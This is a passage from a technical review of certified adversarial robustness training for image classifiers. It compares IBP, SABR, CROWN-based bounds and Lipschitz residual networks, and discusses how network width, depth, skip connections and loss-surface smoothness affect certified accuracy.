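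They tested smaller increases on new images, using a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The wider networks below have four times the usual width on MNIST and twice on the other datasets.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard accuracy, usual → wider | Certified accuracy, usual → wider | Change in certified accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% | +0.13 |
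| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% | +0.44 |
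| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% | +0.15 |

Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but with IBP at 8/255 it fell by 0.19 points.

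Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the standard CNN7 with three random seeds per method. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of certified accuracy for SABR was 0.22 points at 2/255 and 0.62 at 8/255. For IBP it was 0.68 and 0.28. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run, so the two SABR gains and the IBP loss on CIFAR-10 could all be chance variation. The SABR gain on MNIST at 0.3 is large compared with the standard deviation there, which was only 0.06. Still, ten of the eleven changes are increases. If width made no difference, that many increases would occur less than 1% of the time, so width probably helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

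Better tuning can help about as much as doubling the width. In *CTBENCH*, a retuned SABR network of standard width reached certified accuracies of 63.61% at 2/255 and 35.34% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both higher than those of the wider networks in the table. However, its standard accuracy at 2/255 was 77.86%, two points below that of the wider network, so part of the gain in certified accuracy came at the expense of standard accuracy.

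Width matters more when a network is too small for its task. Mao and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. Certified accuracy rose from 67.71% with 100 neurons per layer to 73.77% with 200 and 79.89% with 400. CNN7 already reaches 98.10% at this radius, so extra width can add little.

At 2/255, certified accuracy may also understate the benefit of width, because the verifier in Ladner and colleagues' tests left more images unfinished for the wide CNN7.

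### Does tightness explain the difference?

Mao and colleagues explain the different effects of depth and width by how loose the bounds are before training. Tightness at initialization falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For linear networks with 500 neurons per hidden layer, their formulas imply that going from 7 to 13 layers lowers the upper limit on tightness by a factor of about 5,700, while making a seven-layer network 16 times as wide lowers it by a factor of only 64. IBP training has to tighten the bounds, which restricts the weights. A deep network needs much more tightening than a wide one.

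The measurements after training only partly fit this explanation. As the networks became wider, tightness fell gradually and accuracy rose, as expected. As they became deeper, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers but then rose again. The networks beyond the peak certified fewer images even though their bounds were becoming tighter, so loose bounds at the end of training can't explain the decline.

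Mao and colleagues interpret the rise in tightness as a sign of stronger regularization. On this view, IBP training restricted the deeper networks so much that they could no longer fit the images well. This agrees with the general shape of both curves, since accuracy and tightness moved in opposite directions, but it doesn't explain why the change comes at seven layers.

Another possible cause is that training switches off too many neurons in deep networks. Local tightness depends only on the neurons that are on for a given image. If few are on, fewer routes through the network have contributions that could cancel, so IBP loses less precision by ignoring cancellation. With a single route left, tightness is exactly 1. A network with so few active neurons would also classify badly. This explanation is plausible because IBP training does tend to switch neurons off, but checking it would require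 counting the active neurons at each depth.

### Tightness under different training methods

The best depth may also depend on the training method, because some methods make the bounds much tighter than others do. Mao and colleagues compared five methods on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network described earlier. One of them, COLT, uses no intervals and trains with more precise bounds than IBP.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard / certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard / certified accuracy, 8/255 |
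|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial training) | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between methods mean little. The tightness values are much further apart. At 2/255, IBP's bounds are about 800 times as tight as those from adversarial training, and SABR's are about 180 times as tight. Standard accuracy falls with each increase in tightness. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, whose bounds are still very loose, while at 8/255 it is highest for the two methods with the tightest bounds.

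Changing the size of SABR's box varies tightness gradually. On CNN7 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that shrinking the box loosened the bounds and raised both standard and certified accuracy, until its radius was about 0.4 times the full radius. In tests on a three-layer network, tightness depended mainly on box size and much less on the radius at which the network was meant to be robust.

These results make it risky to apply the depth curve to newer methods. Mao and colleagues measured it with plain IBP, which restricts the weights most. SABR and IBP-R restrict the weights less at small radii, so the best depth for these methods could be different.

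The four-layer network's results are weak evidence of this, as it may differ from CNN7 in more than depth. At 2/255, CNN7's certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than the four-layer network's with IBP and 5.1 points higher with SABR, but 1.1 points lower with IBP-R. The verifier had 200 seconds per image for the four-layer IBP and SABR networks and 1,000 for CNN7, which probably accounts for a little of CNN7's lead with those methods.

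### A later comparison with a smaller network

*CTBENCH* also includes results for CNN5, a smaller plain network with five layers, on MNIST at 0.3:

| Method | CNN5, certified accuracy | CNN7, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88% | 93.80% |
| SABR | 92.62% | 93.68% |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49% | 93.90% |

CNN7 is about one point better than CNN5, but both networks used settings tuned for CNN7. For IBP, the choice of code affected the result far more than the choice of network. With the same settings in the code of De Palma and colleagues, CNN5 reached only 81.81%.

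The two networks also fail on mostly the same images. With IBP, CNN7 could not certify 620 of the 10,000 test images, and CNN5 also failed on 526 of those. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 48 images. Some images seem to be hard to certify regardless of network size, which limits how much changing depth or width can help.

### Width in adversarial training

The benefit of width in certified training seems to conflict with an earlier result about adversarial training. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predictions stay the same under attack, whether correct or not. Accuracy under attack counts only images whose predictions are both stable and correct.

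The main training method was TRADES, whose loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The first three results in each row use λ = 6, as in the original TRADES work.

| Widening factor | Standard accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under attack | Best λ | Accuracy under attack at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
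| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At a fixed λ, stability falls as the network gets wider. Accuracy under attack still rises by more than six points from the narrowest network to the widest, because the widest network classifies many more images correctly. The widest network does best only with a higher λ, so researchers who tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a wide one can miss part of the benefit of width.

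Wu and colleagues avoid a full search for λ on the wide network by keeping the ratio between the two parts of the loss close to its best value on a small network. For the widest network, this gave λ = 16.43 and an accuracy under attack of 56.46%. The method took 50 hours on a graphics card, including tuning the small network, compared with 192 hours for trying six values of λ on the wide one.

Part of the fall in stability comes from how it is defined. At λ = 6, about 90% of the images that the narrowest network misclassifies count as stable, probably because the attack only pushes them further from the correct class. A wider network misclassifies fewer images, so it has fewer of these stable errors. Among correctly classified images, the share that withstands the attack rises slightly, from 62.7% for the narrowest network to 63.8% for the widest. But with ordinary adversarial training, the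 same share falls from 62.1% to 58.5%, so width can make correct predictions less stable.

The same calculation for certified training largely removes the conflict. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7 at 2/255, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified barely changed for SABR (from 79.3% to 79.2%) and fell from 77.6% to 77.1% for IBP-R. Certified accuracy still rose for both because the wider networks classified more images correctly. With IBP at 8/255, the share fell from 72.2% to 71.0%, which was enough to lower certified accuracy. The share rose slightly for IBP at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255. Greater width thus improves classification fairly reliably under both kinds of training but has no consistent effect on how robust the correct predictions are.

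Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why width might reduce stability. For fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove an upper limit on how steeply the loss can change near an image. This limit grows in proportion to √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. An upper limit doesn't prove that wider networks are less stable, but the steepness they measured during training was also greater in wider networks.

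Later theoretical results are more mixed. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that width hurts average (not worst-case) robustness when a network has too few parameters for its data and helps when it has more than enough. When the weights change little during training, depth helps with LeCun initialization and hurts with He initialization. These results don't cover certified accuracy, but they are another reason not to assume that seven layers is optimal in general.

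### Depth with skip connections

The networks of Wu and colleagues had 34 layers, nearly three times as many as the deepest plain network in the IBP experiment, but they also had skip connections and were trained adversarially, so their results can't show how depth affects IBP training. Comparing plain networks of different depths also can't show what effect skip connections would have.

Skip connections could raise or lower that curve. If deep plain networks do badly because training doesn't find layers that copy their input, skip connections should help, since they make copying easy. But IBP doesn't account for cancellation between a block's two paths, so adding blocks could loosen the bounds. Repeating the 3-to-13-layer experiment with a skip connection around each pair of convolutions would show which effect is stronger.

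## Measurements of the loss surface and of training stability

The main argument for skip connections is that they make good weights easier to find. The difficulty of finding them depends on the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the network's weights for a fixed set of training images. Training starts at a random point on this surface, and each step is meant to move downhill.

### How to measure a loss surface

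CNN7's loss surface has one dimension for each of its roughly 17 million weights, so researchers can only plot slices of it. They take the current weights θ, choose a direction d, and compute the loss at θ + td for a range of values of t. The direction may be random or follow the gradient.

Slices of the loss surface can mislead if the direction isn't scaled to the size of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the output. Relative to the size of the weights, a step of fixed length then changes the first layer much less and the next layer much more, so the same classifier can look flat or steep.

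Researchers also compare the gradients at consecutive training steps. They measure the length of their difference and their cosine distance, which is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Large changes mean that the gradient is a poor guide to the loss surface one step ahead.

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with distance. The loss 50w², for example, has the gradient 100w. A learning rate of 0.005 halves w at each step, but a learning rate of 0.03 turns w into −2w, which is farther from the minimum. High curvature therefore requires a small learning rate. The full matrix of second derivatives for CNN7 would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ entries, so studies usually estimate the curvature along a training step from the change in the gradient.

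### Skip connections in ordinary training

Hao Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss surface for CIFAR-10 networks with and without skip connections. They scaled each filter's part of each plotting direction to the size of that filter's weights, which avoids the problem with slices described above. With 20 layers, the surface around the trained weights was fairly smooth even without skip connections. With 56 layers, skip connections kept the surface smooth, while networks without them had chaotic surfaces. Wider networks also had smoother surfaces.

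Chen Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that a larger perturbation radius increased the curvature of the loss surface, scattered the gradients, and made it harder for training to leave the region around its random starting point.

In the IBP experiment of Mao and colleagues, plain networks fitted their training data worse once they had more than seven layers. Skip connections might therefore become useful at much smaller depths in certified training than the first result suggests. If that result applied directly, they would hardly matter for a network as shallow as CNN7.

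In IBP, the gradient of the bounds can pass through the skip connection unchanged, just as in ordinary training, but the skip connection also widens the intervals and raises the loss. We can't tell from this reasoning alone which effect is larger. Most measurements of bound-based losses were made to study why IBP often trains better networks than tighter bounds do, rather than to compare these effects.

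### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds of bounds. To measure tightness, they plotted the share of images that each kind could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the radius grew, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each kind and certified each network with the same bounds used to train it.

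| Bounds | Area under the curve | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Here, CROWN-IBP uses CROWN for the final output throughout training, without the usual shift to IBP. DeepZ is equivalent to the linear bounds that Wong and colleagues used to train their residual networks. hBox handles linear layers exactly but, like IBP, replaces the output of each unstable ReLU with an interval.

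hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so for any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies, and possibly more. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox could therefore never give lower certified accuracy on the training images than training with IBP. In practice it gives lower accuracy, which suggests that it finds worse weights.

### Continuity

One possible reason is that the loss jumps. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with either a flat line at zero or the line "output equals input", whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower bounds. When w is at most 0, it uses the flat line, which gives a lower bound of 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses the other line, and the lower bound drops to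 w, which is close to 0.

Suppose training minimizes this lower bound by gradient descent, starting at w = 0.5. Each step reduces w, and the bound falls towards 0. If a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps to 1. The surface is flat there, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move w back.

hBox has jumps for a different reason. Let two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and let the output be their difference, which is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives each the interval [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0.

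IBP has no such jumps, because it uses only continuous operations (sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs). DeepZ is also continuous, because the lines it uses for an unstable ReLU gradually approach the exact line as the neuron becomes stable. On a five-layer MNIST network, Jovanović and colleagues found jumps in the bounds of hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, but not in those of IBP or DeepZ.

They also tested the effect of jumps more directly by adding slack to IBP's intervals before every ReLU. One version adds a constant amount on each side. Another adds an amount between zero and that constant, which jumps as the bounds change. The version with jumps is always at least as tight, so if it trains worse networks, looser bounds can't be the reason. With slack of up to 2, the constant version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4% on MNIST. The version with jumps reached 78.3% with one jump per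 unit of distance, 68.0% with 100 and 11.3% with 1,000, about the same as guessing. With slack of up to 0.5, all versions were within about 1.2 points of each other. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but only if they are large and frequent enough.

### Sensitivity

DeepZ is continuous but still trains worse networks than IBP, so discontinuity can't be the whole explanation. Jovanović and colleagues propose sensitivity as another factor. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as one polynomial in δ divided by another. The sensitivity is the highest degree that these polynomials can have. A high degree allows many local minima where training can get stuck.

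For example, take a neuron that computes ReLU(wx + ½), with x in [−1, 1] and w above ½, so that the neuron is unstable. IBP's bounds are 0 and w + ½, which are both straight lines in w. DeepZ multiplies the neuron's lowest input, ½ − w, by the slope (w + ½)/(2w), and its lower bound is

(1 − 4w²)/(8w).

The next layer adds many such fractions. Putting them over a common denominator multiplies the denominators, so the degree grows with the number of neurons.

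In a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the sensitivity is at most 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. Each additional layer multiplies the limit for DeepZ and CROWN by 300. The sensitivity of IBP and hBox is 1 at any depth. Real slices are much simpler than these worst cases, but on an MNIST network DeepZ was highly sensitive from early in training.

A skip connection changes neither property for IBP, because the sum of two continuous functions is continuous and the sum of two straight lines is a straight line. By these criteria, residual and plain networks are equally easy to train with IBP. But this measure of sensitivity varies only the first layer's weights, while training changes all layers at once. The chaotic loss surfaces of deep plain networks in ordinary training appeared when all the weights were varied together.

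Continuity and sensitivity also don't explain the order of the methods in the table. CROWN-IBP does badly on both, yet it beats hBox and DeepZ on CIFAR-10. It even beat IBP by 0.7 points in one other test, which used a fully connected network on images of clothing.

### Smoothness during training

Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the loss surface of networks during training on CIFAR-10 (*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, 2021). They increased the radius from 0 to 8/255 and recorded how much the loss varied along the gradient and how much the gradient changed between steps. Early on, CROWN-IBP and DeepZ had lower losses than IBP, as expected from their tighter bounds. But their losses varied much more along the gradient, and by the end of training IBP had the lowest loss of the three.

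Their theoretical explanation uses the final form of a linear bound,

g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. IBP uses only flat lines for its ReLUs, so g is zero and the bound is just b. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change, and two of its three terms vanish when g is zero. However, the proof assumes that the gradient of b changes smoothly. For IBP, b is the whole bound, so this assumes much of what the theorem is meant to explain. Jovanović and colleagues also object that CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate the theorem's assumptions because their bounds jump. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

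Lee and colleagues also designed a method that combines tight bounds with a smooth loss. It starts from CROWN-IBP and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines with a single gradient step, which tightens the bound and tends to set many slopes to zero. The table gives verified errors on CIFAR-10, computed with each method's own bounds.

| Radius | Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | Method of Lee and colleagues |
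|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Shallow | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 2/255 | Deep | 55.48% | 46.22% | – | 47.89% |
| 8/255 | Shallow | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 8/255 | Deep | 70.86% | 73.34% | – | 68.44% |
| 16/255 | Shallow | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

Tight bounds are better at 2/255, but IBP does better than CROWN-IBP and DeepZ at the larger radii. The finding that tighter bounds train worse networks therefore applies mainly to large radii. The deeper network improved CROWN-IBP by almost four points at 2/255 but made practically no difference to IBP, so conclusions about network size may depend on the bounds used in training.

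These results also help explain why CROWN-IBP usually shifts to IBP bounds as the radius grows. Lee and colleagues cite figures showing that the shift reduces verified error from 73.34% to 66.94% at a radius of 8/255, but raises it from 46.22% to 52.26% at 2/255.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues tried to smooth the loss surface instead of changing the bounds. They replace the loss at θ with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution centered at θ with standard deviation σ. They prove that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss doesn't grow too fast.

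Slices along the gradient of the CROWN loss for CNN3, a small three-layer network, show how σ affects the loss surface. The original loss had jumps and a poor local minimum. The minimum remained at σ = 10⁻⁶ but disappeared at σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, where the curve was also much smoother. At σ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ the loss was almost flat, which leaves little gradient for training to follow.

The average can't be computed exactly, so two approximations were tested. PGPE shifts the weights by the same random amount in opposite directions, compares the two losses, and estimates the downhill direction from many such pairs. It needs no gradients, so it can detect jumps in the loss, but training a CNN3 with about 5,200 weights took 304 hours of GPU time. RGS is up to 40 times faster. It averages ordinary gradients at a few nearby points, and two points were enough in these experiments.

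With PGPE, CROWN trained better CNN3 networks than IBP at every radius tested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN reached 38.95% certified accuracy and IBP reached 34.09%. But IBP reached 37.69% with ordinary training, so the reversal is partly due to PGPE working poorly with IBP.

RGS made it possible to test larger networks. All certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Network | Weights | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | MTL-IBP |
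|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | 6,800 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 41.14% | – |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| Wide CNN5 | 1.25 million | – | – | 59.34% | 56.36% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | – | – | 63.24% |

Smoothed CROWN's lead over IBP grows with depth, from 3.5 points on CNN3 to 9.6 on CNN5. Balauca and colleagues write that the advantages of smoothing increase with depth, but the growing lead seems to come mostly from tight bounds. Without smoothing, CROWN is already 7.8 points ahead of IBP on CNN5, and the gain from smoothing falls from 4.4 points on CNN3 to 1.8 on CNN5. On MNIST at 0.1, the gain also falls, from 1.8 to 1.2 points, though CNN5 had less room to improve there.

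Widening CNN5 also gave mixed results. It increased smoothed CROWN's lead over MTL-IBP from 1.1 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 but reduced it from 0.9 to 0.4 points on MNIST. Smoothed CROWN has not been practical for CNN7 because CROWN bounds take too much computation on that network. RGS itself only doubles the computation.

At 8/255, CNN5 did worse with CROWN than with IBP even with smoothing, reaching 25.25% compared with 29.12%. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised smoothed CROWN to 29.25%, barely better than IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave many more neurons unstable, so a network needs IBP's strong regularization before a verifier can handle it.

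RGS averages gradients from either side of a jump, and these gradients contain no information about the jump itself. CROWN with RGS still did better than CROWN with PGPE on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN3, so sensitivity may matter more than jumps in this setting. However, PGPE probably trained too slowly for a fair comparison.

### Inactive neurons and batch normalization

IBP has a smooth loss but its own stability problem. When a neuron's whole input interval lies below zero, the ReLU outputs [0, 0], so the neuron is inactive and adds no width to later intervals. Switching neurons off therefore easily reduces the IBP loss, but it leaves fewer neurons to classify images. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu (2021) found that most neurons become inactive during IBP training.

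Shi and colleagues counted these neurons in CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They separated batch normalization into its two operations, centring (subtracting the mean) and scaling (dividing by the standard deviation).

| Centring | Scaling | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.37% | 90.57% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.48% | 84.73% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
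| No | Yes | 16.94% | 80.40% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.30% | 75.90% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Batch normalization nearly tripled the share of active neurons and reduced verified error by 4.3 points. The share of unstable neurons, calculated by subtracting the active and inactive shares from 100%, rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

Centring moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer of them lie entirely below it. Why scaling helps is less clear. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes training easier, perhaps by smoothing the loss surface, but this explanation comes from ordinary training and they didn't measure the IBP loss surface. We also can't tell from the counts whether the extra active neurons caused the lower error, since batch normalization changes other things at the same time.

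The effect of normalization also depends on where it is placed. In plain IBP training with 160 epochs, adding it after the convolutions reduced verified error only from 69.43% to 69.21%. Also adding it after the hidden fully connected layer reduced the error to 67.01%. Under standard initialization, interval widths grow most in that layer.

### Warm-up and the two penalties

Certified training usually increases the radius gradually in a warm-up phase, because starting at the full radius would make the bounds so wide that training could diverge or settle on a useless solution. In the 160-epoch schedule of Shi and colleagues, training uses the ordinary loss for one epoch, increases the radius over 80 epochs, and keeps it at 8/255 for the remaining 79. The radius grows exponentially in the first quarter of the warm-up and linearly after that. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 had used as many as 1,920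 epochs of warm-up. Shortening the warm-up without other changes left more neurons inactive.

A drawback of warm-up is that the gradient at a small radius may point in a different direction from the gradient at the target radius. Lee and colleagues derive a guarantee on the progress of each step that is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At 60 degrees, the guaranteed progress is a quarter of what it would be if the gradients pointed in the same direction. High curvature reduces it further.

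The two penalties in the improved IBP of Shi and colleagues apply only during warm-up. Write Δ₀ for the average interval width at the input and Δᵢ for the average width at layer i. The width penalty for layer i is

max(0, ½ − Δ₀/Δᵢ) / ½.

If the layer's intervals are four times as wide as the input's, the penalty is ½.

The balance penalty looks at the centres of the neurons' intervals. Let r be the sum of the centres of all active neurons divided by the sum for all inactive neurons, ignoring the minus sign. The penalty is

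max(0, ½ − min(r, 1/r)) / ½,

so it applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other. If the active centres add up to 10 and the inactive ones to −40, r is ¼ and the penalty is ½. The same formula applies to each group's share of the layer's variance. Both penalties are averages over the hidden layers.

The width penalty needs batch normalization to work properly. Without it, a network could reduce the penalty just by making all its values smaller.

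With batch normalization and the 160-epoch schedule, the improvements had these effects on CNN7:

| Addition to plain IBP with batch normalization | Verified error |
|---|---|
| None | 67.01% |
| IBP initialization | 67.63% |
| IBP initialization and width penalty | 66.74% |
| IBP initialization and balance penalty | 66.46% |
| Both penalties, no IBP initialization | 66.34% |
| IBP initialization and both penalties | 65.58% |

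Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.4 points. IBP initialization alone didn't help and may have hurt, possibly because it shrinks the ordinary signal while the radius is still small. Combined with both penalties, it reduced the error by about 0.8 points.

IBP initialization seems more useful in networks where the intervals grow faster. Shi and colleagues plotted the verified error on training images for the six-block ResNeXt on TinyImageNet. IBP initialization gave lower errors than standard initialization, and the difference was largest in the early epochs. This is direct evidence that wide initial intervals slow training in at least one residual network. But the plot compares only initializations, so it doesn't show whether the skip connections contributed to the slowdown.

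### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured the surface of a bound-based loss for the same network with and without skip connections. Jovanović and colleagues and Balauca and colleagues used plain networks, Lee and colleagues compared kinds of bounds, and Shi and colleagues recorded errors and neuron states. Other studies may have made this comparison, but measurements showing that residual networks have smooth loss surfaces in ordinary training can't substitute for it.

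An inactive neuron passes no gradient back, so a plain network in which 90% of neurons are inactive has few paths left for the gradient. In a residual block, the skip connection bypasses the neurons in the branch, so the signal survives even if all of them are inactive. Skip connections could therefore make IBP's tendency to deactivate neurons less harmful. But they could also strengthen that tendency, because a block whose whole branch is inactive just copies its input, which keeps its intervals narrow. A deep residual network would then behave like a shallow one. Counting the active neurons in each branch during IBP training would show whether this happens.

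## Networks built for other certificates: Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

Most of the evidence on depth and skip connections so far comes from networks trained with interval or linear bounds. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing have different requirements for a network. A Lipschitz certificate limits how much any change in the input can change the network's output. Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input and counts how often the network predicts each class. Both work best for ℓ2 changes, and researchers have used them with much larger networks than CNN7.

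### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose the network's logits, taken together as a vector, have Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, the vector of logits moves by at most Lε. The margin between the correct logit and a wrong one shrinks fastest when the correct logit falls and the wrong one rises by the same amount. Each then changes by Lε/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2Lε. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

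ε < margin / (√2L).

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, certifying the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. Checking the margin takes one pass through the network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the theorem for general p-norms, and under ℓ∞ the factor √2 becomes 2.

Multiplying every logit by 32 leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the margin and L grow by the same factor, but it does change training. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of 55%, while a margin of 6.4 gives it 99.8%. The usual loss therefore treats an image with a margin of 0.2 as almost undecided, even if the certificate already holds. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixing L at 1, the most common choice, often makes a network too inflexible. In one of its experiments, predicted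 probabilities matched actual accuracy best when L was about 32.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of the layers instead. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product can be far larger than L. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so L is 1.

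Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Applying any number of them in sequence gives a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of their individual constants. This is largely why Lipschitz certificates suit ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the only square matrices that preserve all lengths reorder the values and flip signs, so they can't add two pixels together.

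ReLUs shrink vectors by setting negative values to zero, so most Lipschitz networks use MinMax instead. MinMax splits the values into pairs and puts the larger one first in each. This preserves the vector's length because it only reorders the values.

### Why the usual bound on a residual block is loose

If the branch f of a residual block has Lipschitz constant K, the simplest bound on the constant of x + f(x) is 1 + K. For f(x) = −0.5x, the block computes 0.5x and has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. With 12 such blocks in a row, the true constant is about 0.0002 and the bound is about 130. IBP has a similar weakness, since it adds the interval widths of the two paths.

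The bound is exact only if the branch preserves the direction that it stretches most. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, consider this unlikely, because random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other. If the output of a linear branch with a constant of 1 were always at right angles to its input, the block's constant would be √2 instead of 2. Over 12 blocks, the product of the constants would be 64 instead of 4,096.

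Some residual blocks have much tighter bounds. For a single value x, the block x − 2·ReLU(x) computes −|x|, which has a constant of 1, although the sum bound is 3. CPL and SLL, two layers designed for Lipschitz networks, extend this idea to matrices. Both are residual blocks with a ReLU inside the branch and a constant of at most 1. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every single-output function with that constant, while plain ReLU networks with norm-limited layers can't even represent |x|.

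This advantage hasn't made CPL and SLL efficient in practice. The largest SLL network reached 65.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, but it had 236 million weights. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their own 12-block design, certified accuracy was only 59.5%.

### LiResNet and depth

LiResNet, the network that Hu and colleagues designed, makes the branch linear. Each block computes

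x + Conv(x),

and a MinMax follows the addition. The sum of two linear functions is linear, so the whole block is equivalent to a single convolution. One obtains its filters by adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. The power method then estimates the constant of this merged convolution by applying it repeatedly to a vector, which gradually turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. For Conv(x) = −0.5x, the merged convolution is 0.5x and the estimate is 0.5.

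No skip connection in these blocks passes over a MinMax, so after training every block can be replaced with its merged convolution, giving a plain network with exactly the same outputs. The skip connections therefore change only how training reaches the weights, not what the network can represent. With a small initial convolution, a block starts close to copying its input.

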